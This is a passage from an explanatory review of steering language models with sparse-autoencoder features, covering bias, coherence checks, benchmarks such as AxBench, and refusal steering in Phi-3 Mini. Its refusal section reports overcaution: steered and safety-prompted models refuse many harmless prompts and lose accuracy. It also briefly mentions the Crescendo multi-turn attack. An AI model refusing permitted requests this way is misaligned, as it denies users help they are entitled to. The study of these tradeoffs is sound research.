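| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |
| Pro-life stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
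| Pro-life stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

The pro-life feature affected answers about immigration far more than the immigration feature did. Anthropic calls such changes off-target effects. People who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, and the model may have learned that association, so the effect isn't necessarily a fault in the direction. Even so, a developer couldn't use this feature to change only one of these views.

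The features for neutrality and multiple perspectives did better. Steering towards either one lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature reduced it slightly.

The study had no random-direction control, but random disturbance can't easily explain why the pro-life and left-wing features moved the abortion answers in opposite directions. The researchers also sampled only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy, and never steered with two features together. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a concurrent study, describes its own observations as similar.

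### Measuring coherence

Multiple-choice scores can't show whether a steered model still writes well. Reading thousands of outputs takes too long, so researchers usually rely on automatic detectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, uses a typical one, which flags any text with fewer than 20 characters, the same word six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. A model can write "I ponder on the nature of" in every sentence without being flagged.

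Another common check measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model. Khan and colleagues combined both kinds of check, discarding outputs that were very short, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were too improbable. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of outputs. But the improbability check passes recycled phrases, because they are highly predictable, and may reject fluent text in an unexpected style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found both errors. A comma-separated string of words was only 1.3 times as surprising per token as unsteered text, while a real change of style was 6.8 times as surprising.

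They therefore added a measure of lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. They divided this by its value for unsteered text on the same prompts, so 1 means normal diversity. They called a text intact if at least 60% of its words were different and it never repeated a sequence of five words. In several settings where the usual detector flagged nothing, diversity was about a third of normal.

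Diversity alone isn't enough either. In one setting it was 0.95 of normal, even though the usual detector flagged 30.6% of outputs for other failures. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen haven't checked their thresholds against human ratings. Still, any steering result that relied only on a loop detector is now less certain. *Mind the Coherence Gap* also found coherence problems in practice when it evaluated an automatic steering method from the interpretability company Goodfire.

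### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell of a larger grid. The rows are a single feature, several features together and a random direction, and the columns are coefficients. They filled in parts of this grid for three chat models:

- Qwen3-1.7B, with an SAE of about 32,000 features at layer 20.
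- Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features at layer 20.
- Llama 3.1 8B, with about 65,000 features at layer 19. This is the only one of the three SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

The selected features were especially active when the models answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates them. The unrelated tasks were to give a tomato soup recipe, explain a car engine and describe how to change a tyre.

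One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning phrases such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 96 outputs per coefficient:

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged by the usual detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
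| Diversity relative to unsteered | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

A positive coefficient made disclaimers rarer, though they should have stayed common if the label described the feature's effect. At a coefficient of 500, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. But only one in eight of these outputs was intact, so the introspective text was mostly repetitive.

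The label may be part of the problem. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave another language model unsteered texts that strongly activated the feature, it described the texts as introspective self-reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. With that label, you would expect more introspection at 500.

Steering Gemma gave a cleaner result with a feature whose label covers disclaimers and comparisons with humans. On introspective questions, 97.2% of unsteered outputs contained a disclaimer and 5.6% used a collective "we". At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell to 61.1% and every output used "we", while diversity was 0.98 of normal and 88.9% of outputs were intact. The feature controlled disclaimers in the expected direction, since their rate never rose as the coefficient went from 200 down to −400. The "we" voice was not predictable from the label. Most outputs at −200 contained both "we"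 and a disclaimer, so the voice appeared alongside the disclaimers before it replaced them.

Two more Qwen features show why coherence has to be part of the test. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted how many outputs contained philosophical nouns such as "consciousness" and "reality":

- For a feature about humans creating art, the share rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at 500, then slipped to 91.7% at 1000. This is close to the steady growth that a unit of control should show, although philosophical nouns aren't what the label describes.
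- For a feature about metaphysical questions, the share rose to 51.4% at 500 and fell to 1.4% at 1000. That looks like a switch to other behaviour, but 88.9% of the outputs at 1000 were loops or nonsense.

A test of 50 Qwen features at five coefficients, with 12,000 outputs in all, measured how common real switches are. The rule, fixed in advance, was to flag any feature whose typical words became much rarer while the text stayed coherent. One feature was flagged, but its outputs turned out to be strings of words separated by commas.

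This null result doesn't show that switches are rare. The rule would also have missed the Qwen disclaimer feature, because steering made that feature's typical words more common and because the rule treated surprising text as incoherent. Qwen's text was also already repetitive at the coefficients that changed its style. Gemma and Llama stay coherent under stronger steering relative to their effects, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't run the 50-feature test on them.

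### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed the disclaimer feature together with two other Qwen features, one about philosophy of mind and one about wonder. Suppressing any one of the three at −500 left the unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at −500 produced recipes with the usual layout but invented words and codes in place of ingredients, and an engine explanation that kept repeating "high-pressure". Suppressing any two at −500, or any one at −1000, also broke the engine explanation.

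Three additions of size 500 disturb the model more than one does. The cosines between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the norm of their sum is

√(3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

and the total push is about 955. A fair comparison needs a single direction with a coefficient near 1,000.

To check that two interventions disturb the activation vector equally, researchers can compare two numbers. The norm ratio is the length of the steered vector divided by its original length. The cosine between the steered and original vectors shows how far the direction has turned. Both are 1 without steering. By the earlier formula for the length of a steered vector, a push of 955 at right angles to a Qwen vector of norm 840 gives a norm of about 1,272, so:

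norm ratio = 1,272 / 840 ≈ 1.51

cosine = 840 / 1,272 ≈ 0.66

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.50 and 0.64. These numbers depend on the size of the push and its angle to the original vector, but not on which features it affects. A random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the activation vector, so a random push of the same size gives nearly the same numbers and is a suitable control.

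For Qwen, they tried 50 random directions and counted outputs with placeholder codes. For the other two models, they counted outputs on the unrelated tasks that the usual detector flagged:

| Model | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppressed | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Gemma, amplified | 58.3% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama, suppressed | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

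The pushes in each row were about equal in size, though the one along Gemma's single feature was slightly larger (400 versus 345). In all three models, pushing along the features did more of this damage than pushing along random directions, so the direction of a push matters as well as its size.

The Qwen result is narrower than it looks because random directions also did plenty of harm, though of a different kind. They lowered diversity to 0.65 of normal, the same as the single feature, and the usual detector flagged 8.5% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the three features together. The placeholder detector also matches a code that appeared in the three-feature outputs, which suggests that the researchers designed it after seeing them. However, five of the six matches it found in random-direction outputs weren't really placeholders (one was "fiscal year (FY)"), so the true gap may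 be larger.

To test whether any three features would have had the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked five other triples that were active on the unrelated tasks and matched the originals in total push. Suppressing them produced no placeholder codes in 360 outputs, but the usual detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of those outputs, always more than for the original triple. The choice of features therefore determined the kind of damage, and the original three weren't especially harmful overall.

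The evidence that the features have to act together is weaker. When the pushes were equal in size, Llama's single feature did nearly as much damage as its three features together, so most of the apparent joint effect came from the larger push. Comparing at equal coefficients also exaggerated the joint effect in amplification. At a coefficient of 500, the three Qwen features put philosophical nouns into 88.9% of outputs on unrelated tasks, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none. At 1000, where its push was about the same size as the joint one, the single feature put them into 55.6%.

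### Whether effects add up

Features would combine most simply if their separate effects added up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure how closely this holds. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features, remove the contributions of a random subset, and record how the model's response changes. They then predict the response from a constant plus one fixed effect for each remaining feature.

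Suppose features A and B each raise a score by 1, but together raise it by 3. The four scores are then 0, 1, 1 and 3, with a variance of 1.1875. The best prediction that adds a separate effect for each feature misses each score by 0.25. This leaves an average squared error of 0.0625, or about 5% of the variance. Ma and colleagues call this share the additivity residual.

The experiments covered three models and six tasks, such as choosing the right verb form. The features' separate effects predicted the ranking of new feature subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task. SAE features were also more additive than arbitrary directions. On verb forms in Mistral 7B, the median residual was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for random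 rotations of the same contributions.

Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions. Predicting the response from each feature's separate effect left 64% of the variance unexplained and gave a rank correlation of 0.59. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the unexplained variance to 39% and raised the rank correlation to 0.78.

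The removal and steering experiments used different features and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But removal only takes out what was already in the model's computation, while steering adds something new. Smaller changes also seem to combine better. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the separate effects predicted the combined results better than they did with full removal in eight of nine settings.

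Modelling pairs is practical for a shortlist, since 16 features form 120 pairs. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million.

### Concepts that need a plane

Some concepts may not have a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for representations that need two or more dimensions. A pair of coordinates doesn't qualify if you can rotate it into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier seems to qualify.

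An SAE can rebuild a point on a circle from two directions, but both would have to be active for nearly every day of the week. Because training favours few active features, the SAE tends to learn many similar directions around the plane instead. Engels and colleagues used this tendency to find the circles. They grouped features with similar decoder directions and examined what each group rebuilt together.

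The researchers tested whether models use the circle of weekdays with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the point for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane they found from SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task.

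A fixed direction can't move every day of the week forward by one. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow around a circle in equal steps of about 51 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which lies between Wednesday and Thursday, so the steering has moved Thursday backwards. A fixed direction can still set the day. Adding 3 times the Monday direction to Thursday gives (2.10, 0.43), which is only about 12 degrees from Monday. In Mistral the angle seems to encode the day, so this might work if the extra length did no harm.

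It isn't known how many concepts are like this. The circles for days, months and years ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on the researchers' measure, but the researchers found few other groups they could interpret. They question whether single SAE features are the right units for explaining a model's computation, but describe their evidence for the wider theory as preliminary.

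### A limited range or a set of directions

These results may mean that a decoder direction is a unit of control only within a limited range of coefficients. Anthropic's range from −5 to 5 supports this, as does the Gemma disclaimer feature. In Llama, too, amplifying a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI had no effect on the unrelated tasks at a coefficient of 5, but at 10 it brought that style into 50–80% of outputs, and 83.3% of them were intact.

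Having some working range is a weak requirement, because almost any direction, even a random one, has a small effect that grows steadily at first. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that the gradient closely predicts the effect of small steering steps. A useful unit has to produce a large enough change before the text or other behaviour deteriorates, and some features may never do so. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of the 100 features that Khan and colleagues tested didn't raise refusals by ten percentage points at any coefficient up to 20. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the outputs became too incoherent to analyse.

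The other reading is that control belongs to sets of directions. The day circle is the clearest case, and Ma and colleagues' steering results show that single effects are an incomplete guide even when each feature works alone. Laptev and colleagues found redundancy among a feature's sources, which also supports this reading.

Both readings are probably right, for different tasks. A strong signal along a single direction may be enough to make a model mention a topic. Stopping a model from using a concept requires dealing with every feature that still carries it. Changing a relation, such as moving any day forward by one, requires a push that depends on the current activation vector. The evidence for single directions is strongest for promoting a topic or style, which is also what most demonstrations do.

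A set of features still needs the other tests. At a given coefficient, steering with a set changes the activations more than steering with one feature, and the text can break down at a lower coefficient, as it did in Gemma. Before attributing an effect to the set, a researcher should compare it with its best single member and with random directions, keeping the total size of the intervention equal.

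## How feature steering compares with prompting and other methods

The simplest way to get a model to write about a bridge is to prompt it to. Prompting requires neither an SAE nor access to activation vectors, so it is the natural baseline for feature steering. The other main alternatives are fine-tuning and steering vectors built from contrasting examples.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on responses that show the desired behaviour. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices, while the related method LoReFT trains a small correction to the activation vectors.

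A difference-in-means vector comes from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without:

v = (average of x over positive texts) − (average of x over negative texts)

Researchers add multiples of v, the average activation on positive texts minus the average on negative texts, to the activation vector, as they would with a decoder direction. How well this works depends on the examples. Suppose every positive text contains "cat" at strength 2, and half of them also contain "happy" at strength 1. With the directions used earlier, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", the positive average is (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4). If the negative texts contain neither concept, v is (2.3, 0.4), and steering with it adds some "happy" along with the "cat". If half of the negative texts also contain "happy" at strength 1, it cancels out and v is (2, 0). The method therefore needs well-matched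 examples for each concept. An SAE needs no labelled examples for training, but somebody still has to find the right feature.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested all of these methods in the same way on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each of two layers per model, they used 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia as concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The supervised methods learned from these responses, and some also used 72 ordinary ones. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and they put this instruction before the user's request.

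The judge model's ratings for concept, fluency and relevance are each 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. In one test from *Steering LLMs?*, with a feature for alcohol turned up, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. The response got 2 for both concept and relevance and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another, with a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for concept but 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0.

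These are the averages for the main methods:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
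| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The average would be 0.165 if 11% of the responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. The difference vector beat it on only 58.7%, so its lead is much less consistent than prompting's.

The linear probe is a weight vector trained to tell the two sets of texts apart. It was among the best methods at detecting concepts, scoring 0.940 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but among the worst at steering. A probe does much the same job as an encoder row, so this is further evidence that a good detector can be a poor steering vector.

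The test favours SAEs in one way, because every concept comes from the label of a feature in the dictionary. But if a label is wrong, the judge scores the SAE feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods learn from examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor scores partly to the labels, and say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

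They also ignored the labels and instead picked, for each concept, the feature that best separated the positive from the negative training examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the feature chosen by its label was evidently often not the best detector of the concept. Steering didn't improve, however, and its average score was 0.157.

### Three causes of a low score

A feature can score badly because the researcher picked the wrong one when another in the same dictionary would have worked. The coefficient may also be too small to change the text, or so large that it ruins it. Or the direction may not produce the behaviour at any coefficient.

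A badly set coefficient is unlikely to explain most of AxBench's result. Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for every concept, chose the best on five requests and scored it on five others. A choice based on five requests is noisy, and they didn't vary the coefficient within a response, but the search still had a fair chance of finding coefficients that worked for the SAE features.

Like SAE steering, ReFT-r1 adds multiples of a single direction at one layer, but it learns that direction from the examples, partly by making the wanted responses more probable. It averaged 0.543, so adding one direction can work much better than it did with the SAE features. The problem therefore lies mainly in the directions that Wu and colleagues took from the dictionaries. AxBench tested at most two features per concept, so its results don't show whether the same dictionaries contained better directions.

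### Better-chosen features

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. After they filtered features by output score, steering on Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.546 at layer 20, close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, and 0.470 at layer 31, above its figure for ReFT-r1. Both averages are about half of prompting's score or less.

The comparison isn't strict, because the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts and the filtered averages cover fewer. The benefit of filtering at layer 20 also depended heavily on the cut-off. Cut-offs of 0.001 and 0.01 gave only 0.373 and 0.338, compared with 0.293 without a filter.

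Even without the filter, Arad and colleagues' scores were well above AxBench's, so selection can't explain that difference. One possible reason is the coefficient, which Arad and colleagues scaled to the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues scaled it to the steered feature's own maximum.

*From Input to Output* (2026) is a cleaner test of feature selection because it keeps the steering procedure fixed. It covers 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A language model predicted whether each feature would steer towards its AxBench concept, using descriptions of what activates the feature and what steering with it does. This filter and the output-score filter chose from the same steered responses, so neither could benefit from a better steering coefficient.

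A stricter filter keeps fewer concepts, so the paper plots the average score against the share of concepts kept and compares the areas under the curves. The two-sided descriptions gave an area 30.5% larger than the output score did and 23.2% larger than no filter, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered average was 0.140, and raising it by 23% gives about 0.17. Prompting scored 0.731 at that layer in AxBench, so better selection from the same features was not enough to match it here.

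### Labels from annotated posts

*Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, changes the labels as well as the selection. It takes its labels from the tags that people attach to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, count the feature as predicting the tag.
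2. Compare these predictions with the real tags, using the threshold that gives the best match.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

The match score is a version of F1, a standard measure that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. The paper adjusts it to make scores comparable between common and rare tags and to give false alarms more weight. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1. This favours features that are active almost only on posts about the tag's subject.

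The tests used layers 17 and 32 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. For several forums, the average AxBench score for SAE steering was about level with LoRA's but lower than prompting's. LoRA scored 0.58–0.60 on the same model in the original benchmark. The paper plots its SAE averages without listing the values, so this comparison is approximate.

The two sets of scores use the same model and scoring scheme, but different layers, concepts and requests. The tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags, so part of the SAEs' improvement probably comes from easier concepts. The new average covers the best matches between features and tags, while AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list of labels.

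The paper also suggests that AxBench's scores were low partly because it used one coefficient for all features. This seems to be wrong, since Wu and colleagues describe choosing the coefficient separately for each concept. The paper's own control is also evidence against this explanation. When the new steering procedure was tested on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, it chose a separate coefficient for each feature, but its scores were still largely consistent with AxBench's. This suggests that the features and labels were the main cause of the low scores, but it is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' much higher unfiltered scores.

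Both the choice of features and the new labels seem to matter. The selected features steered better than random ones even when the judge scored them against their old labels. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so steering's overall deficit must come largely from fluency and relevance. The paper describes feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and as more useful for checking labels than for production. It also reports that the approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

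The judge is another source of error. When a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the output 0 for concept. A feature labelled "training" made the model repeat the word "hypertrophy" and also got 0, although the word suggests that the label was right.

### Single features and difference vectors

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two kinds of vector on tasks where a program can check the answer. Xie computed the difference vector by running prompts with and without an instruction, such as to reply in lower case, and averaging the change in activations. The candidate features were those among the most active on the last prompt token with the instruction but not without it.

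For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, steering without the instruction gave these success rates:

| Format | Difference vector | Best single feature | That feature's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% | JSON |
| Lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | Nothing to do with lower case |
| Upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% | Rules in user agreements |

The best steering vector beat the written instruction on both tasks, where the instruction achieved 80.0% for lower case and 70.1% for upper case. These tasks seem to suit steering because the same change applies to every token of the reply.

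JSON shows how much the choice of feature matters. Steering with three features whose labels were about JSON had success rates of 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%, while adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt achieved 67.1%. The difference vector achieved 97.6%, which shows that a suitable direction existed at that layer, although none of the three features had it.

Xie found no usable feature for making the model include a particular word. The most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction. Xie concludes that no single feature direction strongly encodes this behaviour. That is plausible because the required word changes from prompt to prompt, but Xie checked only the top features on one token.

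Many methods avoid relying on a single feature by steering with a set. There is a close connection between these sets and difference vectors. Because the decoder is linear, the difference between the average reconstructions of positive and negative texts is

Σᵢ (average fᵢ on positive texts − average fᵢ on negative texts) dᵢ

Keeping only some of the features in this sum gives a filtered difference vector. This could remove concepts that happen to differ between the two sets of texts, such as "happy" in the example.

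*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested four rules for choosing sets of SAE features to steer with, typically 100 or more at a time. The tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and controlling whether a model relies on its memory or on the prompt when they conflict. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, all four rules beat the ordinary difference vector in five of the six combinations of model and task. On Llama, the best rule raised the success rate for sentiment from 38.2% without steering to 65.6%, compared with 45.0% for the difference vector. Because the sets were so large, these results are only weak evidence about whether a single feature is a useful handle.

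The rules rank features by how their activations differ between the two sets of texts. Adding more features helped at first, but success then levelled off or fell. Some random subsets of the top-ranked features beat the standard choice. For toxicity, one rule's top five Gemma features included one about medical test results. Its activations presumably differed between the two sets for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

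The paper's remedy is to start from the top-ranked features and add others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones. The idea is that the SAE may have split one concept into several features, some of which rank low. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and rule, but by less than 2 percentage points in 19 of them. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%.

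### Strength over the course of a reply

A coefficient that is right for the first word can be wrong for the rest of the reply. Xie also steered base versions of Gemma 2 towards step-by-step reasoning on maths problems. With a constant coefficient of 600, the 2B model wrote "Since Since Since" and continued to repeat the word. At 200 it kept some of its accuracy, but still did poorly. Xie therefore reduces the coefficient as the reply goes on:

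α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, ω sets how fast the coefficient falls, and k sets how steep the fall is. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the coefficient is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second, 22 for the third and about 1 for the eighth, so the model is almost unsteered after the first few tokens.

These are the accuracies when the last number in the reply counts as the answer. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school maths problems.

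| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Difference vector | 12.1% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| SAE feature | 16.8% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| One word added to the prompt | 16.4% | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

The added word, "Since" for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model, matches the SAE feature's effect. Xie claims in the abstract that SAE features outperform difference vectors on mathematical reasoning, but the feature did worse than the difference vector on GSM8K with the larger model. The added word did almost exactly as well as the feature in all three columns. Because the steering decays so steeply, it mainly affects how the reply begins, and the model then continues as usual. The repetition under constant steering was therefore largely due to the coefficient. With the coefficient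 corrected, the direction worked, but it did little more than supply an opening word.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied which tokens they steered while keeping the direction and coefficient fixed. Their direction is the normalised sum of the decoder directions of several features that are more active on texts with the target behaviour. At each token, the dot product of the activation vector with this direction measures how well the text already matches the target. For suppression, they reverse the sign. One method steers only the tokens with the lowest match, using a threshold set to steer a chosen share of all tokens.

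A second method adds memory. If e_t is how far token t falls short of the desired match, the method keeps a running average

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t

and steers each token with a probability that rises with both e_t and ē_t. With β = 0.1, a single token that is one unit short raises the average by only 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65. The method therefore reacts more to a sustained drift than to a brief dip.

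Eshraghi and colleagues tested base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on reducing toxicity and on expressing fear or sadness. When they could steer only a small share of tokens, their two methods for choosing tokens changed the behaviour two to three times as much as choosing at random. For the emotions, steering about half the tokens with the memory method had 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them.

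They steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered ordinary requests, to measure how much steering degraded its replies. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The last column gives the share of replies that GPT-5 mini chose over the unsteered reply.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of different word pairs | Preferred |
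|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| The half with the lowest match | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen with memory | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |

Steering every token did much more harm than steering a well-chosen half, though memory made little difference to quality. Some of the harm that seems to come from a bad direction may therefore come from steering more tokens than necessary. Every method used the same direction, so the results don't show whether that direction was good. Both methods changed behaviour more than a prompt did, except when they steered very few tokens. This doesn't contradict AxBench, because the models prompted there had been trained to follow instructions, while these base models had not.

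### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Feature steering can perform poorly even when the feature and coefficient are well chosen. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

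They then clamped the candidates to 12, one at a time, and measured refusals on 250 prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect. They selected it by its effect on refusals, so a misleading label can't be the problem. They tested a range of clamp values and chose 10 as a compromise and 12 for maximum safety.

Wild Guard and XSTest both contain safe and unsafe prompts. Crescendo is an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

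| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
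| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The system prompt, which told the model to consider safety before responding, stopped more Crescendo attacks than steering did, but it raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts much less. It also made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The model did far better on the general benchmarks with the system prompt than with steering.

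Steering along this direction evidently makes the model refuse more, but doesn't improve how well its refusals separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. On Wild Guard, the unsteered model's refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. Clamping the feature to 10 raised both rates by more than 30 points but left the gap almost unchanged at 50 points. Clamping it to 12 reduced the gap to 28 points.

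O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores. They suggest instead that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had assumed. The clamp value probably matters too, since raising it from 10 to 12 halved GSM8K accuracy. A lower value would reduce scores less but also prevent fewer unsafe answers.

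O'Brien and colleagues mention conditional steering, a remedy that others have proposed for refusal vectors. It would steer the model only on certain prompts, so it could leave exam questions and maths problems unsteered. But it needs a reliable way to recognise unsafe requests, and the refusal direction doesn't provide one.

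## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

A direction can change what a model writes without being a unit the model computes with. The difference vector (2.3, 0.4) from the earlier example steers towards cats, even though the choice of texts mixed a little "happy" into it. An SAE's decoder direction could also be a mixture. On the realist view, a good SAE finds units that the model uses, while the pragmatic view treats a dictionary as one of several useful ways to divide up the same activation vectors.

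Whether dictionary features are the model's own units may not matter for promoting a topic. It matters more for suppression, because clamping a feature to zero removes a concept only if the feature is active wherever the model uses that concept. It also matters for monitoring and for deciding whether a result about one dictionary applies to another.

If features are the model's own units, the same features should appear when only the SAE changes, for example when it has a larger dictionary or different random starting weights.

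### Feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In an example of feature splitting, the smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, each more specific than the original.

In this example, splitting increased roughly in proportion to the number of usable (not dead) features, which was about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million in the three dictionaries. We can't infer a rule from one city, but we would expect this pattern if the SAE simply divided each subject more finely whenever it had spare features.

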